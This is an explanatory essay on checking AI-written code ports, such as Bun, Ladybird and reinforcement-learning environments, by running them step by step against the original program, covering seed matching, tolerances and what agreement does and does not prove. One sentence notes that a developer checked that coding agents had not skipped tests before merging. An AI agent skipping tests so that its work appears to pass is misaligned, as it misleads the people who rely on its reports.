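# Checking AI-written ports by running them step by step against the original program: what agreement shows and what it leaves open

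## What the check is and which claims it is used to support

A port is a rewrite of an existing program in another programming language or framework. People port software to make it faster, to gain the safety checks of a newer language, or to move it onto different hardware. They then need to know whether the port behaves like the original program, which is called the reference. When the two are compared, whatever the reference does counts as correct.

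Someone who translates a program by hand learns a good deal about where the translation might be wrong. Someone who gives the job to coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run programs and act on the results, doesn't gain that knowledge. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude agents translated Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of the language Zig into Rust. The job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner read a lot of the new code, but the change added over a million lines, which is too much for anyone to know as well as code they wrote themselves, so most of the confidence in the port has to come from running it.

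One way to check a port is a rollout comparison, which runs the reference program and the port through the same sequence of steps and compares their outputs at every step. The method suits programs that advance in discrete steps, and reinforcement learning simulators are among the best fits.

### Environments and the need for speed

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, usually a neural network, to choose actions based on what it observes. The policy learns by acting in an environment, a program that takes an action at each step and returns an observation, a reward and whether the episode has ended. An episode is one run from reset to termination. In Pong, the action moves a paddle, the observation might contain the positions of the ball and paddles, and winning a point earns a reward.

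Most environments involve chance, such as a shuffled deck or the direction of a serve. The program gets its chance events from a random-number generator, a deterministic procedure that expands a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Two runs of the same program with the same seed and the same list of actions should therefore produce the same episode.

*Jaxnasium* (Ponse, Plaat and Moerland, 2026) describes the usual interface, in which `reset` starts an episode and `step` advances it by one action. Its version of `step` returns two separate flags to distinguish a game that ended because someone won from one cut off by a time limit. If a port confuses the two, a policy trained on it can learn the wrong behavior even when every frame looks right.

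People rewrite environments because training needs an enormous number of steps. Ponse and colleagues describe two rounds of rewriting. Researchers first moved slow Python simulators into compiled languages such as C++, but transferring data between the CPU running the environment and the accelerator running the neural network was still a bottleneck. Writing the environment in JAX, a Python library that compiles array operations for accelerators, lets the environment and the network run on the same chip and can reduce training from days to minutes.

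The speed gain from a GPU port depends on running many copies of the program at once. *ReForge* (2026), a project on the algorithms that choose picture quality in video streaming, reports speeds for CPU and GPU versions of a simulator. One CPU process ran 172,000 steps per second, while the GPU version ran 285 with a single environment. With 262,144 environments in parallel, the GPU version reached 49.3 million steps per second, which is 287 times the speed of the single CPU process but only 11.7 times that of the whole 24-core processor. A useful port therefore often has to reorganise the program around large batches, so a reviewer cannot simply compare the two versions line by line.

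### Differential testing

Checking one program against another is an old idea. In *An Effective Test Strategy*, Sturgis (1985) described testing a component at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto against a simpler simulation of what it ought to do. Sturgis ran both on randomly generated sequences of operations and compared their behaviour. Two of the design rules also apply to environments. The component should be wrapped so that it behaves deterministically, and every sequence should be exactly repeatable so that the programmer can narrow down a failure by repeatedly halving the sequence. Sturgis acknowledged that the strategy lacked the theoretical completeness of formal verification.

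The name "differential testing" came later. McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998) addresses what it calls the ugliest problem in testing, deciding whether a result is right. A machine can generate millions of test inputs, but no one can work out millions of correct answers. Differential testing avoids this problem by running several comparable programs on each input. If one of them gives a different result, the input may have exposed a bug.

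A disagreement between two programs suggests a bug but does not prove one. Two C compilers can give different results and both be correct, because the C standard leaves some choices open. If there is a bug, it may be in either program. McKeeman reports that most of the bugs this method exposed at the computer maker DIGITAL were in the compilers used for comparison.

Porting removes some of that ambiguity by treating the original program's behaviour as the standard. McKeeman notes that when a new compiler replaces an old one, its makers want it to duplicate the old behaviour so as not to upset existing users, and the comparison flags every disagreement, "correct or not". A rollout comparison uses the same convention, so a port that fixes a bug in the reference fails, while one that reproduces the bug passes.

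*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes a recent example outside reinforcement learning. Kling used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to port parts of the JavaScript engine in the Ladybird web browser from C++ to Rust, about 25,000 lines in two weeks. The port had to produce byte-for-byte identical output. Besides running the test suites, Kling browsed the web with both versions running in lockstep and checked that their output matched for every script. To pass this strict comparison, the Rust code deliberately imitates how the C++ version allocates registers. Otherwise, the two versions could produce different bytecode with the same meaning, and the comparison would flag every difference.

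### The protocol

For an environment, the whole check fits in a few lines:

```
for episode in 1 .. N:
    seed = next seed
    compare reference.reset(seed) with port.reset(seed)
    until the episode ends:
        action = choose one action
        A = reference.step(action)   # observation, reward, ended?
        B = port.step(action)
        if A and B differ, or differ by more than the tolerance:
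            report the episode and step, and stop
report "no divergence in N episodes"
```

The harness chooses each action once and passes it to both programs. If each program had its own policy for choosing actions, a small difference in one observation could lead to different moves, and the harness would then be comparing two different games.

The check compares the programs at every step because errors may not show up in totals. Two programs can reach the same final score by different routes, and a reward that comes one step late doesn't change the sum. The check stops at the first divergence because later mismatches may only be consequences of it. Once the ball has bounced in one program but not the other, for example, later mismatches are little help in finding the cause.

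The harness also compares only outputs. Suppose a port of a card game miscounts the cards left in the deck. If the observation does not include that count, the two programs will match until a player runs out of cards, so an episode that ends before then will pass the check.

Seeds are matched when both programs receive the same random draws at the same points. Giving both programs the same seed number does not guarantee this. In *ReForge*, for instance, an ordinary sequential generator would have failed, because a simulator that advances many environments together uses random numbers in a different order from one that advances a single environment.

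Finally, "differ" can be defined in two ways. If the check requires an exact match, any difference in a compared output at any step counts. If it allows a tolerance, written ε, numerical outputs count as different only when the gap between them exceeds a fixed amount. Scientific codes often need a tolerance. *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting of a 250,000+ Line Legacy Weather Simulation Code* (2026) concerns a program whose results shift slightly when it moves to a GPU, so the people porting it have to decide which shifts are acceptable and which are defects.

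### Five ports of reinforcement learning environments

Karten, Appapogu and Jin (March 2026, revised May 2026) ran the fullest test of this method on agent-written code. They had a coding agent, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, write fast versions of five environments. Humans wrote the prompts and designed the structure of the tests, and the agent wrote all the code.

| Port | Reference | Target | Lines in port | Comparison |
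|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmuRust | PyBoy, a Game Boy emulator (C and Python) | Rust | – | exact |
| PokeJAX | Pokémon Showdown, a battle server (TypeScript) | JAX | 55,629 | exact |
| HalfCheetah JAX | HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner (Gymnasium, with the MuJoCo physics engine) | JAX | 1,202 | tolerance, ε = 10⁻³ |
| TCGJax | Pokémon TCG Pocket, a card game (Python) | JAX | 4,235 | exact |
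| Puffer Pong | Pong from the PufferLib library (C) | Rust and JAX | – | exact |

The five differ a lot. Pong consists of a few rules about a ball and cost about five cents to translate. HalfCheetah simulates the mechanics of a jointed body in contact with the ground and cost $3.26. The card game had no existing program to port, so the team first built a 29,526-line Python reference from rules published on the web, then ported that. They kept this reference out of public repositories, so the agent could not have memorised it from its training data.

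PokeJAX is structured very differently from the program it ports. To suit the GPU, it computes the effects of all 1,370 possible moves at every step and keeps only the result for the move the player chose. With this design, a training run that would take over four days against the original server finishes in under 15 minutes.

Karten and colleagues check each port at four levels. Level 1 consists of component tests, which check single functions against known answers. For example, adding the hexadecimal numbers 3C and 12 on the emulated Game Boy processor must give 4E. Level 2 tests whether modules work together, such as whether a processor instruction lasting 12 cycles moves the display circuit forward by 12 cycles. Level 3 is the rollout comparison, over 100 episodes with matched seeds and actions. Level 4 is a policy transfer test, in which a policy is trained in one program and its score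 is measured in both.

If a port fails at any level, the agent repairs the code. All five ports eventually passed the transfer test and 100 episodes, four of them by exact match over those episodes and HalfCheetah within its tolerance. The number 100 was a judgement. One reason given for it is that PokeJAX showed no new kind of bug after episode 47.

### Four claims

"All five passed" is a fact about some runs on some machines. People want to conclude more than that from it, and how much more varies a great deal. It helps to separate four claims:

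1. The programs agreed on the runs tested.
2. The programs disagree on at most a stated share of runs drawn the same way.
3. Policies trained in one program do as well in the other.
4. The programs agree on every seed and every action sequence.

Claim 1 follows from a pass almost by definition, if the harness did what its author thinks it did. That condition is worth checking when an agent helped write the code. Before merging the Bun port, Sumner checked by hand that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped any.

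Claim 2 is a prediction about new runs based on past ones, so it needs statistics. Suppose that one episode in fifty contains a divergence. The chance that none of 100 independent episodes contains one is 0.98 to the power 100, or about 13%. A clean result over 100 episodes therefore makes frequent disagreement unlikely but does not rule out rare disagreement. The claim also covers only new episodes "drawn the same way" as the tested ones. If the harness pressed buttons at random, the claim covers only random button-pressing, which may never leave the first room of a long adventure game.

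Most people who train policies mainly care about claim 3. A port needs separate evidence for claims 2 and 3 because neither implies the other. A trained policy visits parts of the game that random actions never find, so claim 2 can hold while claim 3 fails. Claim 3 can also hold without claim 2, since scores are averages and two programs can give a policy the same average while disagreeing on many individual steps.

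Claim 4 is the one that the word "equivalent" suggests, and it is how Karten and colleagues formally define the term. Write F for the output of the reference and G for the output of the port at a given step. Then for every seed ω, and every sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₜ of any length,

F(ω, a₁ … aₜ) = G(ω, a₁ … aₜ),

or, for continuous quantities, the two sides differ by no more than ε. Under exact matching this would settle everything else, since a policy could not tell the two programs apart.

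Sampling cannot cover every possible run. An environment with four possible actions and episodes of 100 steps has 4¹⁰⁰ action sequences for each seed, around 10⁶⁰, and a hundred episodes cover almost none of them. Sampling can still be informative, because most sequences pass through the same few thousand lines of code in slightly different order, and a run that exercises a line correctly is some evidence about every other run that uses it. It gives much less evidence about code that few runs reach.

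Bun shows what can survive there. Sumner merged the port after every test had passed on all six platforms; on one Linux system alone the suite made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Users and developers still found 19 regressions, all since fixed. One of them lowered the number of file names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Any test with a smaller project would pass, and so would any rollout comparison, however many episodes it ran, unless somebody thought to try a project that big. (Bun's tests compared results with expected answers and did not run the two versions in lockstep, but the gap between tested and untested inputs is the same.)

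PokeJAX has a more direct problem with claim 4 because the port leaves out some minor modules that handle edge cases in the rules. If a legal battle can reach one of those cases, the two programs will probably behave differently on some seeds and action sequences, even though they matched on 100 episodes.

Karten and colleagues know that their evidence is narrower than their definition. They state in the March version that the evidence is empirical and covers only tested inputs, and they acknowledge in an appendix that rollouts cannot cover all possible action sequences. But neither of their headline terms, "semantic equivalence" in the March version and mostly plain "equivalence" in the May revision, limits the claim to the runs tested. According to the May abstract, the method "confirms equivalence for all five environments". A reader who stops there will come away with claim 4, whereas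 the 100 episodes directly establish claim 1 and, with some assumptions about how the team drew them, a version of claim 2.

*Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting* (2026) words its claim more carefully. It describes agents that port parts of Geant4, a toolkit for simulating particles passing through matter, to GPUs. The checks include fresh random-number sequences and some machine-checked proofs about selected requirements, but acceptance means only that the code passed the required checks "within their stated domains, not universal program equivalence".

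## Giving both programs the same random numbers and requiring identical output

A rollout comparison works only if both programs use the same random numbers. If different random numbers make an attack hit in the reference and miss in the port, the outputs differ from then on, and nobody can tell whether the port has a bug. When the programs are written in different languages, giving them the same seed is almost never enough to make their random numbers match.

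### Why one seed gives two different episodes

A random-number generator keeps a number, its state, and applies a formula to it for each draw. Languages and libraries use different formulas. Python's standard library uses the Mersenne Twister, which has a state of about 2,500 bytes. Pokémon Showdown, the battle server that PokeJAX reimplements, has used a much simpler generator that multiplies the state by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the last 64 bits. According to the comments in its source file, Pokemon Showdown's *PRNG*, it imitates the generator in the fifth generation of Pokémon games. Even if both generators start from the same seed, such as 42, they produce unrelated numbers.

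JAX makes it harder to give both programs the same random numbers. Most generators keep a hidden state that changes with every call, so the third draw depends on the two before it. JAX instead has the program pass a key to each random function, and the same key always gives the same number. To get a new number, the program first splits the key into new keys. So JAX has no "third number in the stream" to match with the reference's third number, unless whoever writes the port builds one.

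Programs also convert raw bits into dice rolls in different ways. Suppose two generators both produce the 32-bit number 3,000,000,000 and the game needs a roll from 1 to 6. One common method takes the remainder after dividing by 6, which is 0, and adds 1 to get a roll of 1. Another method multiplies the number by 6, divides by 2³² and rounds down, which gives 4, then adds 1 to get a roll of 5. Both methods are fair to about one part in a billion.

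Even if a port copies the generator and the dice perfectly, it also has to make the same number of draws in the same order. pkmn is a separate, much faster engine for Pokémon battles, written in Zig, and its developers test it against Showdown. pkmn's *Testing* describes how hard it can be to match Showdown's draws. When two Pokémon have equal speed, a simulator needs a random draw to decide which one goes first. Showdown's internal design creates many ties that the original games don't have, and each one uses a draw.

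The pkmn developers decided that copying this design was not worth it and changed the reference instead. They patched Showdown to settle most of these ties in a fixed order, and they require their engine to match the patched version, which still makes some unnecessary random draws. If Showdown gets into a state that the engine can't reproduce, the test abandons that battle and starts another. The developers report on pkmn's project page that the vast majority of battles come out the same and that they have documented when they don't. This is a good result, but the agreement is with a modified reference, on battles that avoid the known problem cases.

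### A battle turn with two draws

In this example, an attack hits 85% of the time and does 20 to 29 points of damage. Each turn uses two random numbers between 0 and 1. In the reference, the attack hits if the first number is below 0.85, and the damage is the second number multiplied by 10, rounded down, plus 20. To keep the example simple, the reference draws the second number even after a miss. The next two numbers in the stream are 0.30 and 0.90.

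| Program | Hit check | Damage roll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 is below 0.85: hit | 0.90 gives 29 | 29 damage |
| Port that rolls damage first | 0.90 is above 0.85: miss | 0.30 gives 23, not used | no damage |
| Port with an 80% hit chance | 0.30 is below 0.80: hit | 0.90 gives 29 | 29 damage |

The port that rolls damage first is a good simulator. The two numbers are independent and equally distributed, so its attack also hits 85% of the time and does the same damage on average. A policy trained on it would learn the same game. But the port fails the comparison on this turn. It matches the reference on only about 10.5% of turns, so its chance of matching on five turns in a row is about 1 in 78,000.

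The port with the wrong hit chance passes, although its attack hits too rarely. Its result differs from the reference only when the first random number falls between 0.80 and 0.85, which happens once in 20 uses on average. If the attack comes up 100 times, the check will almost certainly catch the bug, since the chance of a pass is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it comes up only ten times, the check has about a 60% chance of missing the bug.

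Errors that affect fewer draws usually take longer to detect. In the first generation of Pokémon games, attacks with a listed accuracy of 100% actually miss about once in 256 tries because of a programming mistake. Suppose the reference reproduces this mistake and the port corrects it. The two programs will disagree on about one draw in 256, so after 100 uses there is still about a 68% chance that the port has matched the reference every time.

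Matching the draws is nevertheless much more sensitive than running the port many times and checking whether the hit rate looks like 85%. A tester who checks the hit rate needs about 430 uses of the attack to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 80% from one of 85%, and has to accept the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. With matched draws, 32 uses give the same chance of detecting the difference, and bad luck can't produce a false alarm.

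Real programs often skip the damage roll after a miss. A JAX port that computes every branch, as PokeJAX does with its moves, may well draw random numbers for both the hit and the damage every time. After the first miss, the two programs would be one place apart in the shared sequence of random numbers, and nearly everything later in the episode would differ.

### Ways to match the draws

The most direct way to give both programs the same random numbers is to port the original's random number generator, bit for bit, along with the game. The arithmetic takes some care. JavaScript's ordinary numbers represent whole numbers exactly only up to 2⁵³, so Showdown's source file stores the 64-bit seed as a list of four smaller numbers. JAX uses 32-bit numbers by default, so a JAX version has to split the seed differently. The ported generator is easy to test, because the tester can produce a million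 numbers from each program and compare them before any game starts.

With a ported generator, the comparison covers the probabilities, the conversion into dice rolls and the order of the draws. But if the team later switches to JAX's built-in random functions for speed, training will depend on code that the comparison never ran.

A tester can instead log every random draw the reference makes and have the port read its draws from the log. Pokémon Showdown already keeps part of such a record. Its help page *Why correct RNGs seem "wrong"* explains that saving a battle's replay also saves its inputs and random seed, which anyone can use to regenerate the draws.

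If the log contains raw random numbers such as 0.30, the port has to compare them with its own hit chance, so the test can reveal a wrong hit chance. If the log contains results such as "hit" instead, the port never uses its hit chance, and the port with the 80% attack would pass however many episodes the tester ran.

Replaying either kind of log bypasses the port's own sampler, the code that will supply its random numbers in training, so replay can miss bugs there. Suppose the port passes the same JAX key to the hit check and the damage roll, an easy mistake with explicit keys. Both draws are then the same number. A hit requires a number below 0.85 and 29 damage requires at least 0.90, so an attack can never do 29 damage. It does 28 damage half as often as 27, and the average damage of a hit falls from 24.5 to about 23.8. Replay can't expose this bug because the log supplies separate numbers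 for the two draws.

The sampler therefore needs a separate test, in which the port runs with its normal random numbers and the tester measures how often each outcome occurs. In this case the tester would have to count hits and random numbers together, because the error shows only in how they combine. The hit rate is still 85%, and each draw by itself has the right distribution, so separate counts would not reveal it.

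Both programs can also read their random numbers from a list that neither of them generated, as in pkmn's unit tests. The tester can then choose the draws instead of waiting for them to come up. A single first draw of 0.84 exposes the port with the wrong hit chance, because the reference hits and the port misses. The pkmn tests also check at the end that the program used every number on the list, since leftover numbers could point to a bug. The developers have to do the extra work of writing two lists, because the engine needs a different number and order of draws when it imitates Showdown than when it imitates the original games.

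A variation gives every draw a label, such as "turn 12, player 1, hit", and calculates the number from the label and the seed. The order of draws then no longer matters, so the port that rolls damage first correctly passes. JAX can derive keys this way, so the port could keep the same scheme in training, and the comparison would cover the sampler it really uses. But someone has to add the same labels to both programs, and an extra draw may go unnoticed because it no longer changes the numbers that later draws receive.

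Testers who use an outside stream of random numbers also have to change the original program to accept it. If the original used its own generator wrongly, for example by restarting it every turn, the change removes that behaviour from the comparison.

### What Karten and colleagues report

Neither the March version nor the May revision of *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026) explains how the seeds were matched across TypeScript, C and JAX.

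The difficulty varies a lot between the five. HalfCheetah uses chance only to vary the runner's starting position and speed, so copying the starting state into the port is enough. A Game Boy has no random number generator for the emulator to match, so its games make their own random numbers. Pokémon Red does this partly by reading a hardware timer that advances with the processor. If the emulator gets an instruction's duration wrong, the game's random numbers eventually change, so requiring an exact match on such a game is a rather severe test of the emulator's timing.

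Pong, the card game and PokeJAX need something like the methods above. In the JAX code samples that Karten and colleagues print, the step function takes a state and an action but no random key. If the finished environments work the same way, anything random in a step has to come from the stored state. That state could contain either a JAX key or the state of a ported generator, and the samples don't show which.

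The gap matters most for PokeJAX. The pkmn developers, working on older generations of the games, could not match Showdown's draws without patching it, and Karten and colleagues don't mention any patches. They may have found a neat solution, but a reader can't tell whether they ported Showdown's generator or replayed finished results. If they ported the generator, the 100 exactly matching battles are decent evidence about the hit chances of common attacks, but if they replayed results, the battles are no evidence about hit chances.

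One of the paper's six tests for Pong also bears on the ports' own samplers. It checks a statistical distribution, which is the right sort of test for a sampler. The outcome is unclear because one table lists Gemini's port as passing all six tests, while a note under another table lists this test as failing for both Gemini's port and a port by Claude, and attributes the failure to sample size.

The policy transfer tests probably also used the ports' normal random numbers rather than matched draws. Policies trained on the Python card game won 57.5% of their games in the JAX port and 54.3% in the Python original. With matched draws and an exact port, they should have won almost exactly the same games. If the draws were unmatched, a badly wrong sampler could have shown up in the averages.

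### Randomness that no seed controls

A seed controls only the random number generator, and programs can vary from run to run for other reasons. The simplest precaution is to run the reference twice with the same seed and actions and compare the outputs. If they differ, comparing the port with the reference is pointless until someone finds out why.

A common cause of differing output is the order of items in a hash map, a data structure for quick lookup that may list its items in a different order each time the program runs. Ladybird's *Commit graph* (2026), a log of changes to the browser's code, contains an example. The C++ compiler for JavaScript kept variable names in hash maps, so the same script could produce differently numbered variables on different runs. Kling fixed this in February 2026 by sorting the names alphabetically. He also made the compiler always choose the lowest-numbered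 free register, a slot for holding a value. Kling explained that this work was preparation for the Rust version, because regressions are much easier to find when both compilers should produce identical output. The changes did not make the browser better at running JavaScript.

Threads and asynchronous code cause a similar problem, since the operating system determines which of two tasks finishes first. Showdown has such races, which according to the pkmn developers easily put a side-by-side run out of sync. Their benchmark avoids the asynchronous interface and calls the battle code directly. It also gives each player and the battle itself a separate random number generator, so the order in which they draw numbers doesn't matter.

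The code that picks the actions can also get out of step in the sequence of random numbers. In a Pokémon battle, a player sometimes can't know that a choice is unavailable until the server rejects it. If the test player draws a new random number after a rejection, a harness that encounters the rejection will use one more number than a harness that could see the available choices in advance. The pkmn developers describe a workaround in which the test player reuses the number from the rejected attempt to pick from the corrected list of choices.

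Clocks and live input need the same kind of discipline. A game that reads the time of day must get a fixed time from the harness, and a key press must belong to a numbered step rather than arriving whenever it arrives. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best when transitions are reproducible, and that network calls or physical hardware in the loop may need extra engineering. (On a GPU, even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, which is one reason physics simulators need a tolerance.)

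All these fixes make the tested program slightly different from the one people use. For example, a race that appears only when two threads run at once will not appear in a harness that runs everything on one thread.

### Why a single differing bit is enough

Once both programs use the same random draws and nothing else varies, testers can require identical output instead of choosing a tolerance. This suits games with discrete rules, where a Pokémon has a whole number of hit points and a card is either in the hand or not. A correct port should match the original everywhere, so one differing bit in one observation proves that the two programs behave differently.

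Even a small mismatch often matters. One missing hit point may mean that the port rounds down where the reference rounds up, and the same rounding could later decide who wins. Over a million training battles, a policy might learn to rely on the rounding error. A test that compared only average damage would have trouble detecting a one-point difference in some attacks.

Sharing random numbers makes the test more powerful. If a port draws one random number too many, its later hit checks and damage rolls all use the wrong numbers, and the two battles soon diverge. Long agreement in a game that relies heavily on chance is therefore good evidence that both programs made the same draws in the same places. In a game without chance, an extra draw doesn't change the output, so the test can't detect it.

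However, an exact comparison also rejects differences that don't matter, such as the change in the order of draws or a different choice of registers in Ladybird. Somebody then has to change the port or the reference, and the program they change may be the better or the worse of the two.

### Errors that stay inside the state

Because the harness compares only outputs, the port can store a wrong value for a long time before anything visible depends on it.

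Suppose a Pokémon falls asleep on turn 4, and the reference sets a counter so that it wakes on turn 7. The port sets the counter one too high. Players can't see the counter, so the observations agree on turns 4, 5 and 6. On turn 7 the Pokémon wakes in the reference but stays asleep in the port, and the harness reports a divergence three turns after the faulty line ran.

Comparing the full internal state would catch this on turn 4 and show which counter was wrong. This comparison is fairly natural for an emulator, because both programs imitate the same registers and memory. In their printed prompt for the Game Boy processor, Karten and colleagues ask the agent to make all registers accessible so that other code can save and load the state.

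Comparing the two programs takes more work when the port has reorganised the game's data. The card game's Python reference keeps a hand of cards as a list, while the JAX port uses a fixed-length array and fills the unused places with a dummy value such as −1. Someone has to write a translation between the two formats and decide which differences count. For example, if the rules never depend on the order of the cards in a hand, a comparison that requires the same order will produce false alarms. The translation can also have bugs, and if it leaves out a field, that field is not compared.

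It takes less work to compare only a part of the hidden state that depends on much of what happened in the run. At the end of a benchmark run, pkmn's developers compare the total number of turns and the final state of the random-number generator, using that state as a checksum. With a simple generator like Showdown's, the final state depends only on the seed and the number of draws. So if the states agree, both programs made the same number of draws in the whole run, though they could still have used a draw for the wrong purpose.

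### Free-running and resynchronised comparison

In a free-running comparison, both programs start from the same position and each then continues from its own state. A harness with access to the state can also run a resynchronised comparison, in which it copies the reference's state into the port before every step, so that each step is a separate test of one update.

Write R for one step of the reference, P for one step of the port, and c for the translation of a reference state into the port's format. For a state s and an action a, with the same random draws on both sides, the resynchronised test checks whether

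P(c(s), a) = c(R(s, a)).

Translating the state and then taking a step in the port should give the same result as taking a step in the reference and then translating. If this holds for every state the reference can reach, and the programs start in matching states and produce matching outputs from matching states, then they agree for whole episodes of any length, because each matching state leads to another. In practice, a tester checks only the states visited during test episodes.

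Karten and colleagues use a free-running comparison, running their 100 episodes from start to finish in both programs. In their Game Boy prompt, they also ask for tests of each processor instruction against input-output pairs from the reference. These tests are much like resynchronised steps, because each one starts from a known state and runs one instruction.

Resynchronising a failing port with the original means that one battle can expose several unrelated bugs. A free-running comparison that stops at a divergence on turn 7 of a 200-turn battle never tests the other 193 turns. With resynchronisation, the harness resets the port's state to match the original's after turn 7 and continues testing. Each report also identifies the step in which the error occurred.

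However, resynchronising the state can hide bugs if the harness compares only the visible outputs. Suppose the port sets the sleeping Pokémon's counter to the wrong value on turn 4. The harness overwrites it with the right value before turn 5, so the Pokémon wakes on time in both programs and the bug never shows in any battle. A resynchronised comparison therefore has to check the whole state after each step. A free-running comparison can rely on outputs alone, provided that the episodes are long enough for hidden errors to surface.

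### Ladybird's JavaScript compiler

The Ladybird browser is an example of exact matching on a larger program, and its public log shows what happened after the port passed. Kling ported the front end of the browser's JavaScript engine, which reads a script, builds a syntax tree of the script's structure, and turns the tree into bytecode, the instructions that the browser's interpreter runs.

Kling required the trees as well as the bytecode to match byte for byte. The port ran 52,898 tests from test262, the standard conformance suite for JavaScript, and 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests, with no regressions. Ladybird (2026) announced in its February newsletter that the Rust version was now the default. Anyone could still switch back to the C++ version, or set `LIBJS_COMPARE_PIPELINES` to run both on every script. In that mode, the browser stopped as soon as the trees or the bytecode differed.

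Comparing the trees as well as the bytecode partly checks internal state, which is useful because mistakes in different stages can partly hide each other. Ladybird's log records that Kling fixed two such mistakes in the C++ version in February. The parser gave a certain kind of exported class the wrong name, and the bytecode generator left out an instruction for it. Together they caused wrong behaviour but no crash. If a port had corrected only one of them, comparing both trees and bytecode would have helped show which stage had changed.

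Browsing is also a good source of test inputs, because websites contain code that no test author would think of writing. But on 1 March, Kling noted in Ladybird's log that the mode had compared bytecode only for code at the top level of a script. The engine compiles a function's body later, when it first needs that function, and "that path had no comparison at all".

Most JavaScript is inside functions, so the released comparison mode had not compared most of the bytecode when Kling wrote in February that the output was identical for all the JavaScript he had encountered while browsing. The test suites did run many functions, but they only required the code to run correctly, which is a weaker requirement than matching byte for byte.

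Kling extended the mode to functions, including nested ones. The log doesn't record whether this exposed any mismatches. In the same batch of changes, he stopped the C++ compiler from emitting unreachable instructions after certain errors. A bytecode comparison would flag that sort of harmless difference, although he didn't link this change to the comparison.

Several failures came to light after the announcement:

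- The Rust code held references to some objects in a form that the engine's garbage collector, which frees unused memory, could not see. If the collector ran at the wrong moment during compilation, it could free an object that was still in use, and the browser would crash later. Kling fixed this on 25 February.
- On the same day, according to Ladybird's log, he fixed a crash on classes that have a regular expression (a text-search pattern) as the initial value of a field.
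- On 31 March, Shannon Booth fixed a crash that occurred when Ladybird opened its own project page on GitHub. The C++ side could not cope with an empty piece of text from the Rust side.

All three bugs involve data or objects that pass between Rust and C++. The old front end was entirely C++, so it had no such boundary for the new code to match. The garbage-collector bug was also in hidden state, so the bytecode could be identical even when the memory behind it was already invalid. The right input would have triggered the other two, but apparently neither the tests nor the browsing before the announcement supplied it.

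On 6 March, Kling moved the parsing of ordinary scripts to background threads to keep pages responsive. With the comparison mode on, the browser still parsed them on the main thread, so side-by-side runs never tested the threaded parsing that everyone else was using.

On 19 March, Kling deleted the comparison code on the grounds that it had validated the Rust version extensively. It had been in the public code for 23 days and had covered functions for 18 of them. Ladybird (2026) reported in its March newsletter that the old front end, about 20,000 lines of C++, was removed too. By the time Booth fixed the GitHub crash, there was no reference left to run. A crash is easy to recognise without one, but a script that compiled to the wrong bytecode without crashing would have been harder to spot.

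## Comparing within a tolerance when the numbers cannot be identical

A card game or a JavaScript compiler works mostly with whole numbers and symbols, so a correct port can match it exactly. HalfCheetah, the simulated runner in the Karten study, works with angles, speeds and forces. Computers store these quantities as floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits, so two correct programs can round the same calculation differently. The tester therefore has to decide how much disagreement to accept, and a badly chosen limit can reject a correct port or pass a wrong one.

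### Why correct programs produce different digits

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits and a 64-bit number about sixteen, so almost every operation rounds its result to fit. Basic arithmetic follows a strict rounding standard, so the same operations in the same order on the same inputs give the same bits on any modern processor. But a port often changes the order, the operations or the number of digits.

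The order matters even for addition. In 32-bit floating point, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the numbers the format can represent near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. A GPU adds up a long list in parallel, in a different order from a program that adds the numbers one at a time, and the two sums usually differ in the last digits.

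Many processors can also multiply and add in one fused operation, which rounds once at the end instead of after each part. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. With separate operations, it rounds 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201 to 1.02, so subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. The fused operation keeps the whole product until the end and leaves 0.0001. The compiler usually decides whether to fuse, so the difference may not be visible in the source code of the two programs.

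Results also differ because mathematical libraries round functions such as exponentials and logarithms differently. Finally, MuJoCo, the physics engine behind the original HalfCheetah, normally calculates in 64 bits, while the JAX port uses 32, so each rounding in the port is about 500 million times coarser.

Several of these causes appeared together in a port of FESOM2, a model of the ocean and its sea ice. In *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model*, Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues (2026) had Claude translate about 74,000 lines of Fortran into C, and then into C++ with Kokkos, a library that lets the same code run on CPUs and GPUs. On CPUs, the C and C++ versions agreed bit for bit over a simulated year. On a GPU they did not, and the team attributed the differences to fused operations, different exponential and logarithm functions, and the order in which numbers were summed.

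### What the usual rules accept

The simplest rule applies the same limit, ε, to every number in the output. If the reference produces b₁, b₂, … and the port produces a₁, a₂, …, the port passes when every difference |aᵢ − bᵢ| is at most ε. Karten and colleagues define agreement for continuous environments this way. A single difference above ε fails the port, however small the others are.

The rule treats all components alike, although they have different units. HalfCheetah's observation includes positions and velocities, and each action lasts 0.05 seconds. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, a constant velocity error of 0.001 metres per second moves the runner 5 centimetres off course, whereas a constant position error of 0.001 metres leaves it only a millimetre off. The reward is even more sensitive, because it depends on the distance covered in a step divided by 0.05 seconds. If that distance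 differs by a millimetre between the two programs, which is just within the tolerance, their rewards differ by 0.02, or twenty times the tolerance.

A common alternative lets the limit grow with the size of the number:

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol·|b|

Here b is the reference value, rtol is the relative tolerance and atol is the absolute tolerance. With rtol = 10⁻³ and atol = 10⁻⁶, a joint turning at 10 radians per second may be off by about 0.01, and one turning at 0.01 radians per second by about 0.00001. The atol term is there for values near zero. Without it, the port would have to produce exactly 0 whenever the reference value is 0. Someone still has to choose atol for each quantity, so the formula doesn't remove the problem of units.

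Averaging the differences is riskier than checking each value, because the average can hide a large error in one of them. Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine (2026), in *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks*, had agents translate a 19,000-line model of plants and the air around them from Fortran to JAX. Their test of each module required every output to match the Fortran within a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. They also describe a looser acceptance rule that required a root-mean-square error below 1% of the reference values. If a module produces 10,000 values of similar size and one is off by 50%, the root-mean-square error is about 0.5%, so the module satisfies the looser rule.

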